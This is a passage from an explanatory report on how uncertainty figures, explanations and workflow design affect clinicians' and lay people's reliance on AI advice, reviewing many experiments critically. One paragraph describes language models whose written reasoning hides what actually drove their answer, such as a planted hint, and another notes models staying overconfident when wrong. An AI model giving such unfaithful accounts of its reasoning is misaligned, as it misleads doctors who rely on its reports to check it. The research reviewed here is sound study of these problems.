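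The simplest is an ensemble. The developers train several networks on the same task from different random starting points, and compare their outputs. Suppose the average probability of a bleed is 50%. If every network gives 50%, the image itself is probably ambiguous. If half of them give 99% and the other half 1%, they have learned different rules, and the training data did not settle which was right. An average conceals the difference, but a standard decomposition reveals it:

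$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}$$

Here $M$ is the number of networks, $\bar p$ is their average prediction, and $H$ is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question runs from 0 (certain) to 1 bit (50–50). The total is 1 bit in both cases, but in the first it all comes from the networks' own uncertainty, while in the second 0.92 bits come from disagreement between them. Networks trained on the same data can share the same flaws, though, and so agree on a wrong answer.

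A Bayesian neural network uses a probability distribution over many possible sets of internal weights, rather than a single set, and averages their predictions. Hullman and colleagues say this gives more meaningful probabilities, but that the computing it requires limits its use with images and text.

Evidential learning needs only one network. For each of $K$ answers, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$, and its epistemic uncertainty is

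$$u = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e_k}$$

With two possible answers and no evidence for either, $u$ is 1. With 49 units of evidence for each, $u$ is 0.02, although the probability of each answer is still 50%. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that also generates artificial unfamiliar inputs, so that the classifier can learn where it should be uncertain. Two members of Tomsett's team helped to develop this version. Generating the inputs makes training more complicated, and they may not resemble the unfamiliar cases that turn up in use.

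Engineers can also measure how far a new case is from the training cases, usually using the features the network has learned to extract. This can work with an existing model, but if the network ignores some aspect of a case, the measured distance won't reflect changes in it.

All four methods can fail to flag an unfamiliar case, and a calibration curve drawn from familiar cases won't reveal this failure. A hospital can check for it by giving the system scans known to be unfamiliar to it, such as children's scans or scans from another manufacturer's machine, and counting how often the uncertainty rises.

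### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and builds the set to contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. It works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one.

Suppose a hospital sets aside 99 scans with known diagnoses. For each scan it computes a score, commonly 1 minus the softmax value the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a high score means the model did badly. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its threshold. (In general, for $n$ scans and an accepted error rate $\alpha$, it takes the score at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up.) For a new scan, the set contains every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis with a softmax value of at least 0.15. A scan with softmax values of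 0.62 for tumour, 0.21 for stroke, 0.12 for bleed and 0.05 for clear gets the set "tumour or stroke".

The guarantee assumes that the new scan and the 99 old ones were equally likely to arrive in any order, which statisticians call exchangeability. The new scan's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If the new scan comes from a different machine or a different kind of patient, the guarantee fails. Tomsett's coalition analysts could rarely rely on it, because they face shifting conditions and hostile manipulation. Hullman and colleagues describe versions that reweight the old cases to match a known shift, and others that move the threshold after recent misses, which requires prompt feedback.

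Even where the assumption holds, the 90% is an average across cases. If a fifth of a hospital's scans were blurred, the sets could contain the right answer for 97% of sharp scans and only 62% of blurred ones, and still average 90%. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that wrongly describe the method as giving "personalized" uncertainty, so it is unreasonable to expect a tired doctor to avoid the same mistake.

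The sets also leave out information she needs. They do not rank their contents or account for how much harm each error would do. In the example, the set excludes a bleed at 12%, which is above the 10% threshold worked out earlier for acting on a possible bleed. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) reports that experts given such sets have classified better than either the expert or the model alone. Its own test is a simulation built on recorded human answers, so it provides little evidence of how someone reads a set under pressure.

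### What language models know and what users think they know

A language model's answer is free text, so measuring its uncertainty takes extra work. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts the methods into three groups. Developers can read the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote, ask it to state its confidence, or ask it the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree.

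A model's stated confidence is the easiest measure to obtain, but Villavicencio and colleagues warn that models often remain overconfident when they are wrong. Checking whether repeated answers agree takes more computing. It can flag the kind of inconsistency that Kelly and colleagues found in *Humanity's First Exam*, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

Users who see only a model's text are poor judges of whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. The people's estimates and the models' internal probabilities were scored by how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75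 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, and on multiple-choice questions they tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. They also take time to read, which makes them even less helpful when people are in a hurry.

When the researchers had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", people adjusted their estimates accordingly. Matching the phrase to the model's internal confidence narrowed the gaps in both discrimination and calibration. But no participant saw a consistently matched set of answers, because the researchers showed the phrases regardless of the model's confidence and then analysed only the responses where the two happened to match. The participants also mostly lacked expertise in the questions, and the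 models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are old, so the size of the gaps may be different now.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether marking each doubtful part of an answer helps people more than describing the uncertainty of the whole answer. They had 192 people without medical jobs answer eight hard medical questions, with help from a language model that was right on four of them. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a map of the reasoning with a score for each step, and a third saw shading on individual words. A control group saw no uncertainty information.

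Shading the words made people agree with the model more often (73.0%, compared with 67.4% in the control group). The reasoning map didn't change how often people agreed, but it made them check outside sources less. They opened a link on an estimated 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web on an estimated 24.7%, down from 34.2%. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took.

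Each display used a different method of estimating uncertainty, so the study can't separate the effect of detail from that of the method. Still, it gives designers no reason to prefer the more detailed displays. The reasoning map is especially worrying for high-stakes work, because people seem to have used the model's description of its own uncertainty in place of independent evidence.

### How people respond to confidence figures

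People respond to a confidence figure, but this does not always improve their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 online workers predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some saw the AI's confidence score, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right on similar people. They followed the AI more often when its confidence was above 80%, and appeared to follow it slightly less often when its confidence was below 60%.

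People who saw the AI's confidence in each case had better calibrated trust, but their accuracy did not improve. The cases that were hard for the AI were hard for people too, and people were less accurate than the AI at every level of the AI's confidence. A low confidence figure gave them a reason to doubt the AI, but their own answer was usually no better, and they could not hand the case to someone else.

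More recent experiments also find small effects. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), an AI's answers more than doubled people's accuracy on a reasoning task, but adding predicted probabilities made no measurable difference. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people felt only slightly surer of their own decisions when the AI was highly certain (about 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6).

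*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* tested whether poor calibration could explain why people don't heed a model's probabilities. In the study, 150 people used rain forecasts to plan outdoor activities and 175 played the part of loan officers. Correcting the probabilities barely changed how closely people's decisions followed them.

The researchers then adjusted the figures for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a model of choice from behavioural economics, people treat a stated probability $p$ as if it were

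$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, the value used in the study, this overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. The researchers applied an approximate inverse, so a true 80% appeared on the screen as more than 90%. People's decisions then followed the predictions more closely than with the calibrated figures, but their trust ratings did not change.

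A hospital should be wary of copying this. The study measured how closely decisions followed the predictions, not whether the decisions were good, and people who follow an AI more closely also follow its errors. The adjustment also deliberately makes the displayed figure wrong, which would mislead a doctor who takes percentages literally or compares them with a threshold.

People can also learn to adjust for an AI's miscalibrated confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) ran 50 rounds in which 200 people saw an AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately found out whether it was. With an overconfident AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the rule.

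The whole session typically took about nine minutes, which suggests that a hospital could show a new doctor old cases at speed, each with the AI's confidence and the true diagnosis. But Li and Steyvers made the signal unusually clear. Someone who used it perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, and a real system's confidence separates right from wrong much less cleanly. (Displaying deliberately cautious probabilities, which helped novices in the blood-cell experiment, trains a different skill, the calibration of one's own judgment.)

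### Performance on similar past cases

Behzad and colleagues tried a signal that does not depend on the model's own confidence. They took an AI that predicted whether people earned more than $80,000, and trained a decision tree to group cases by how likely the AI was to get them wrong. For each new case, they could then report the AI's accuracy on other cases in the same group. Their 272 participants each judged 40 cases, on which the AI was right 80% of the time. One group of participants worked without the AI, and the other groups saw its advice with different information about its performance.

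The table shows average scores and the odds that people followed the advice, relative to people who saw only the advice. The last two columns separate the AI's errors into those where the case-specific figures were appropriately low and those where they were misleadingly high.

| What people saw | Score | Odds of following right advice | Wrong advice, low figure | Wrong advice, high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
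| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Advice only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advice and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Advice and confidence | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Advice and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Telling people the AI's overall accuracy made them follow it more, but their scores were not significantly better than those of people without AI. Both case-specific figures did improve scores, and the averages were slightly above the AI's own 80%, so people and the AI together may have done slightly better than either alone. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, though, so comparisons with it are less reliable.

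In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), Gurney, Behzad and colleagues use what appears to be the same experiment to advise on clinical systems. They write that showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The 2025 results do not support this. When the AI was wrong and this accuracy figure was high, people who saw it had nearly twice the odds of following the AI as people who saw the advice alone. They were misled less than people who saw the AI's confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant.

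Both figures helped overall because they made people more likely to follow correct advice and less likely to follow wrong advice that came with a low figure. They did harm when the AI was wrong and the figure was high. The researchers chose the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a misleadingly high figure, so a hospital would have to find out how common such errors are in its own system. The participants were also lay people who learned the right answer after every decision, which doctors rarely do.

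### What each format asks of a reader in a hurry

These experiments did not test people under a deadline. Zhang's website even made participants wait ten seconds before they could submit an answer. Conclusions about how people act in a hurry therefore rest partly on inference.

A percentage is quick to read but easy to misjudge. "Clear, 85% confident" sounds reassuring, but it leaves a 15% chance that the scan is not clear. If that 15% is all risk of a bleed, it is above the 10% at which the doctor should act. The display could show the chance of a bleed instead, so that she doesn't have to subtract. Words are no safer, since Marusich, Files and colleagues report in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* that people disagree about what terms such as "probably" mean. They add that numbers are more precise but hard to take in when there are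 many, and that even experts misread charts of uncertainty, though practice with feedback seems to help.

Warnings take almost no time to read, but people can learn to ignore them. Villavicencio and colleagues note that the major chatbots all display a warning that they can make mistakes, and that users still often accept wrong answers uncritically. A warning on every answer can't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. Showing it only when confidence is low is better, but there is still a trade-off. Among the 100 scans in the calibration table, a warning on every output below 90% confidence would appear 50 times, and the AI would be right on 31 of those. A warning only on the 60% group would appear 20 times, and the AI would be wrong on 10 of those, but 14 of the 24 errors would have no warning.

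| Format | What the reader has to do | Main risk in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Compare one number with a threshold | Treating a high number as safe when a miss would be very costly |
| Accuracy on similar past cases | The same | Following the AI when the figure is high and the AI is wrong |
| Phrase such as "I am not sure" | Read a few words | Different readers take it differently |
| Set of possible answers | Consider each answer and choose between them | Assuming that an answer outside the set is impossible |
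| Shading on doubtful words | Read the whole text | Agreeing more without being more accurate |
| Map of reasoning steps | Weigh each step | Skipping outside checks |
| Warning on selected cases | Notice it and take an agreed action | Ignoring it if it appears too often |

When a decision has to be made in minutes, the system should probably show one number, the estimated chance of the most dangerous possibility, with the threshold for action marked beside it. The hospital can work out the threshold in advance. If the input is unlike the data the system was trained on, a warning should replace the number, because a confident figure is most likely to mislead in such cases.

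## Giving reasons that expose an error

A confidence figure doesn't help users catch errors that the AI makes with high confidence. Designers hope that showing the AI's reason will. Suppose an AI reads a scan, reports a bleed with 95% confidence, and marks a surgical clip as its evidence. A doctor who recognises the clip can reject the reading despite the high confidence.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a real model built to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The researchers had not chosen in advance which variables it could use, and a closer look revealed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death. This predictor may work well in the hospital that supplied the data, but the model would make errors wherever priests visit at other times. Any doctor can see the weakness, but finding it required examining the whole model,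 which is a different task from judging one prediction at a bedside.

An explanation can expose an error by describing the model, as when the marked clip shows that the AI used the wrong evidence. It can also point to evidence about the patient that the doctor can check for herself. A description of the model is useful only if it is accurate, but the doctor can use evidence about the patient even if the AI reached its answer some other way.

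### What a reader can check

The most common explanations highlight the parts of the input that most affected the output, as a heat map on an image or shading on words. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if each part changed slightly. Others, such as LIME, hide or alter parts of the input and record how the output changes. Either way, the reader learns which parts affected the output but not why. A heat map over the relevant part of a brain scan looks the same whether the model has correctly detected a bleed or misclassified a harmless calcification as one.

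The alternatives let a reader check other things. The times are rough estimates.

| Explanation | What the reader can check | Time | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | Whether the model relied on a sensible place | A few seconds | A misreading of the right place |
| Similar past cases with known diagnoses | Whether the resemblance matters medically | Seconds for an image, minutes for a full record | Important differences between the patients |
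| Written rationale | Whether each stated fact is true and the conclusion follows | Nearly a minute to read 190 words, longer to check them | Facts the text leaves out |
| Model simple enough to read, such as a short points score | The inputs and the sum | Seconds, if the inputs are to hand | Anything the score does not count |

### Making the answer cheaper to verify

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. They compare two uses of highlighted text. People can verify that Einstein was born in Ulm from one highlighted sentence in a trusted source. But highlighted praise doesn't let them verify that a film review is favourable, because the reviewer may condemn the film in the next sentence.

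Seeing how the model reached its answer often doesn't help. A reader won't notice an error if the model's reason for it sounds plausible. When the model is right for a bad reason, a reader who spots the flaw may reject the right answer. Even if she doesn't, she still has to solve the case from scratch, so the explanation saves her no time.

Fok and Weld collected 29 experimental results. In eight of them, people with an AI and its explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In three of those eight, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also outperformed both. The other five were the only results of the 29 in which people could use the explanations to verify the answer. This fits the theory that explanations help when people can use them to check the AI, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after the results were public, so the results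 may have influenced their decisions. The five tasks involved solving a maze or answering various kinds of questions, and none resembles an emergency.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, directly tested how the effort of checking an AI's advice affects overreliance, in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

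The drawn route made no detectable difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes. It did reduce over-reliance on the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, presumably because following a line was far easier than solving a maze of that size. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but did no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

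In one version the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. This has limited practical use, because a system that can detect the crossing could discard the answer itself. Even in the ordinary version, every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, which a misread scan often lacks. The studies support the narrower conclusion that people check more when checking takes little effort compared with doing the task.

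### When explanations persuade

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improved decisions, but the AI was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed the AI's advantage by choosing cases on which it was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer the law-school questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed.

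On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Accuracy was 89% when people saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. As on the law-school questions, explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, a difference the average doesn't show. For the law-school questions, the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option, so even a wrong answer came with a fluent one. Checking that argument took about as much effort as answering the question.

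Book reviews were the exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw its explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the book reviews the AI got wrong were ones people found easy, and Bansal's team suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

The team also tried showing reasons for the second-best answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

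### Written reasoning in medicine

Language models can write a rationale for any diagnosis. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three formats for GPT-4's diagnostic advice in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

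| Format | Average length | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over control | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 209 words | 65% for the first, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The last column shows that radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a plain answer, which doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors. Radiologists also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%), which would be surprising if they were checking the steps closely.

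Part of the gain came from better answers, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it more accurate. When the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage, though it still did better when they adjusted statistically for correctness. The plain-answer and reasoning groups had only four or five wrong diagnoses, too few to establish whether the reasoning helped beyond improving the answers.

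The list did worst at exposing errors. In three of the cases, it included the right diagnosis but not in first place, and radiologists still tended to follow the first one listed. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of rare blood diseases that comes closer to isolating the effect of the reasoning, because doctors saw the model's answer before its reasons. In the study, 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital diagnosed five cases each, first from the admission record, then after seeing ten diagnoses suggested by ChatGPT-o1, and finally after reading the model's reasoning and analysis. Their scores rose significantly after they saw the list but did not rise significantly again after they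 read the reasoning.

Yu and colleagues called an output biased when the right diagnosis was missing from the list. Physicians who saw a biased list had about 46 times the odds of failing to improve, and 54 times after they had also read the reasoning. These estimates are extremely imprecise (the first could be from 6 to 5,868), and they group doctors whom the list misled with those it merely failed to help. Still, there is no sign that the reasoning helped physicians overcome a biased list.

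The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Spitzer's experiment, the reasoning came with more accurate diagnoses. Doctors in Yu's experiment had already seen the list that the reasoning came with, and the extra benefit was too small to detect. They had also committed to two answers by then, which may have made them reluctant to change again.

### Heat maps and similar cases in medicine

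*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found 13 studies of whether explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. The kind of explanation may account for some of this variation. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies, 37 of which used heat maps or similar highlighting.

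In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The heat map's added benefit was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that heat maps prompted were wrong. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. Highlighting relevant data did not protect the nurses in Morey and colleagues' test from over-reliance either.

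Ud Din and colleagues consider similar past cases more promising because they make the reader compare instead of just look, but the evidence is thin. In one study of 16 readers, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

Intensive-care doctors had a lower opinion of similar cases in Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. Nineteen doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin, and an AI recommended drug doses with four explanations on the same screen. The doctors rated the similar cases 1.4 out of 4 for usefulness, against 3.2 for the explanations overall. The difference may arise because a radiologist can compare two images at a glance, but comparing two intensive-care patients means going through many measurements.

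The doctors looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, but almost all the extra looks went to the recommendation. Each explanation drew an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference the study was too small to confirm. The doctors seem to have noticed that something was wrong without turning to the explanations to find out what.

### Whether the explanation is true to the model

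A doctor who rejects an answer because the model seems to have used bad evidence needs to know that it did. A simple test for heat maps is to replace a trained network's internal weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot have depended on what the network learned. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledged that some popular heat-map methods fail such checks.

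*Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that heat maps can be unstable, can change with how software prepares the image, and may highlight regions that aren't valid evidence of disease. Highlighting such regions is a fault in the map only if the model did not rely on them. If it did, the map shows the doctor that the model relied on invalid evidence, which the doctor needs to know. For text, *Clinical AI in Radiology* notes that the words a model attends to most are not always the ones that influence its output most.

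A model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to the question, such as a note that a colleague suspects a stroke. If the model switches its answer to stroke but its reasoning discusses only the scan, a reader can't tell that the hint caused the switch. Spitzer and colleagues themselves cite evidence that such explanations can be unfaithful and therefore of little use for verifying a model's reasoning.

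Explanations are least meaningful when the input is unlike the model's training data, as in the camouflage example. If a classifier trained on head scans receives an image of a knee, a heat map may accurately show which pixels affected the diagnosis, but the underlying calculation has no medical meaning.

Fok and Weld reply that for a single decision, being able to verify the answer matters more than knowing how the model reached it. If a model attributes a patient's collapse to an interaction between two drugs listed in the chart, the doctor can look up whether they interact, even if the model's answer was actually based on something else. This is a good defence of rationales that cite checkable facts, but not of heat maps, which give the doctor information only about the model.

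### Models people can read directly

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should build models people can read for high-stakes work, instead of explaining opaque models after the fact. An added explanation cannot match the original model in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the original. She also disputed that readable models must be less accurate, especially when the data are meaningful items such as age and test results. Her argument is strong for such data. In a short points score, the priest's visit would have had its own line, and a doctor could have removed it before anyone used the model.

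Images and free text are harder to explain. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so doctors couldn't interpret a list of pixel weights. Developers have to build in concepts that doctors use, which experts usually have to label, and the resulting explanations may still mislead. *Proto-Caps* describes a model that judges whether lung nodules are malignant and supports its prediction with scores for the nodule's attributes and example images of them. Six radiologists tried it, and the explanations made them more accurate when the model was right but more likely to err when it was wrong, even though they said the explanations matched their own criteria. Doctors may simply find an explanation easier to accept when it uses their own vocabulary.

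Readable models therefore seem most valuable before use, when someone has time to look for faults like the priest's visit. *In Search of Verifiability* cites two studies in which readable models gave decision makers no significant advantage over opaque models with added explanations.

### Choosing an explanation

A hospital can judge any proposed explanation by asking which error it would reveal, to whom, and in how many seconds. For example, a box drawn around a suspected bleed can reveal a false alarm in the time it takes to examine one spot, but not to a junior doctor who can't tell a bleed from a calcification.

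If the AI reports that the scan is clear, it has nothing to put a box around, so the doctor or a colleague has to search the whole scan to find a missed bleed. A missed bleed is also more harmful than a false alarm. Mazes have the same asymmetry. If the AI's route goes through a wall, that route is wrong, but another route may still exist. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of software that stages cancers, found a similar gap. One type of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions but not the logic that turned the lesions into a stage.

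Asking staff whether they like an explanation won't answer these questions. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 25 of the 33 studies that measured understanding reported an improvement. Only six of the reviewed studies explicitly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice, and only two of those found that they did. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) likewise want researchers to judge explanations by how well people and AI perform together. They suggest using language models as a cheap way to screen competing designs first, but not to replace tests on people.

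A hospital's own test should include wrong advice and measure how long clinicians take to check the AI's explanations. If checking an explanation takes longer than reading the scan unaided, the doctor is better off reading the scan. The test could also shuffle the reasons attached to the AI's advice without telling clinicians, as *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did with insulin doses. If staff follow the advice just as readily with shuffled reasons, they are not using the reasons to check it.

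## Arranging when and how the advice appears

A better explanation may not help staff who don't check the AI's advice, but a hospital can also change the procedure around the advice. It can decide whether doctors see the advice before or after judging the case, whether the display adapts to each doctor, how many AIs give an opinion, and what doctors gain by thinking independently.

People's use of AI advice has plenty of room for improvement. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. After wrong suggestions, people gave up 94 of their 203 right answers (46%). After right suggestions, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%). They were about as likely to give up a right answer after wrong advice as to correct a wrong answer after right advice, though the researchers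 present the result as over-reliance.

### Judgment first

In medicine, checklists and diagnostic time-outs force doctors to look again at a first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied this idea, known as cognitive forcing, to AI advice. In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient they thought was highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after clicking, waiting 30 seconds, or giving their own answer, which they could then revise.

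When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time. Forced reflection raised this to 27%, but people with no AI got 49%. Over all the meals, people were right 57% of the time with forced reflection and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that when its advice was right, people were right about 67% of the time with forced reflection and 72% without it. Forced reflection seems to have helped people avoid some bad advice but also made them miss some good advice, and the two effects cancelled out. The figures combine the three versions, so they don't show which one helped.

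Forced reflection may also help least where people need it most. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forced reflection failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly on people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can increase mental load and reduce performance or trust, so designers can't simply add more.

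In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested gentler versions. Non-experts judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, people could press a key to see the AI's answer, and did so for only 27% of the pairs. They were less accurate on pairs the AI had right than when its answer appeared automatically, and slightly more accurate on pairs it had wrong, though that gain could be chance. People who asked for the answer tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

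In another experiment, people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. The table gives the errors as shares of all pairs.

| Error | AI's answer shown from the start | Shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right answer from the AI | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted a wrong answer from the AI | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | | 1.92% |
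| Total | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying or withholding advice can reduce over-reliance but increases under-reliance. The key-press experiment supports the claim about under-reliance, but this experiment suggests the opposite. People rejected right answers less often but agreed with the AI's errors more often (2.82% against 2.12%), because the procedure gave no warning when the person and the AI made the same mistake. The difference in total errors was not statistically significant.

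Judging first can also make people use good advice more. In *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026), 130 people attempted two well-known puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. They could click on ready-made questions to ask ChatGPT, whose replies were always right. Those who could ask from the start asked 0.63 questions on average and scored 49%, while those who first had a chance to answer alone asked 1.33 and scored 67%. People who find a puzzle easy have no reason to ask for help, but a second look may make them doubt their answer. However, the second group also had two attempts at each puzzle, which might have raised their scores even without ChatGPT. The experiment did not test over-reliance, because nobody saw wrong advice.

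Requiring people to answer before they see the advice is useful only if they take that first answer seriously. The poor first answers in the nephrology trial suggest that people may not do so when they expect advice.

### Adapting to the person

A fixed procedure treats doctors the same whether they trust the AI too much or too little. The experiments in *Adjust for Trust* used a display that adapted to each person. Laypeople each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 written cases. After every problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

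The switch rate rose with people's latest trust rating, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95. The researchers calculated one switch rate for each level of trust, which hides most of the variation between individuals, so this result may not conflict with the weak link between questionnaires and behaviour in other studies.

The display added reasons for the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. In a test with a real language model and laypeople, this cut the under-reliance rate at low trust from 65% to 44%, and the over-reliance rate at high trust from 56% to 42%. Showing explanations every time worked less well, and always showing supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate. A forced 10-second pause at high trust also reduced over-reliance. At low trust, a false 10-second message that the AI was "thinking" made little difference.

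This method would be hard to use on a hospital ward, because doctors would have to rate their trust after every case and learn the right answer immediately. The researchers tried to infer trust from the record of past cases instead, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ratings. The display also depends on how much the doctor trusts the AI, not on whether the AI deserves it. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a doctor who rates her trust at 9 out of 10 is well calibrated, and showing her reasons to doubt the AI could lead her to reject good advice.

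Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose an indicator that needs no trust ratings. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that chooses repeatedly between options, like a gambler choosing between slot machines, but has some information about the situation before each choice. Here the information $x$ consists of facts about the case together with the opinions of the person and the AI. One version gives each possible answer $o$ the score

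$$\text{score}_o = \theta_o^\top x + \sqrt{x^\top A_o^{-1} x}$$

The weights $\theta_o$ come from past results, so the first term is the expected reward for answering $o$. The matrix $A_o$ summarises the cases in which the algorithm has already chosen $o$, and the second term is large when the new case is unlike them. The algorithm picks the answer with the highest score, marks the opinions that match it as trustworthy, and updates its weights when the result arrives. The second term makes it try answers it has little data on. This is harmless with old records, but in a hospital the algorithm would sometimes back a doubtful diagnosis to learn from the outcome.

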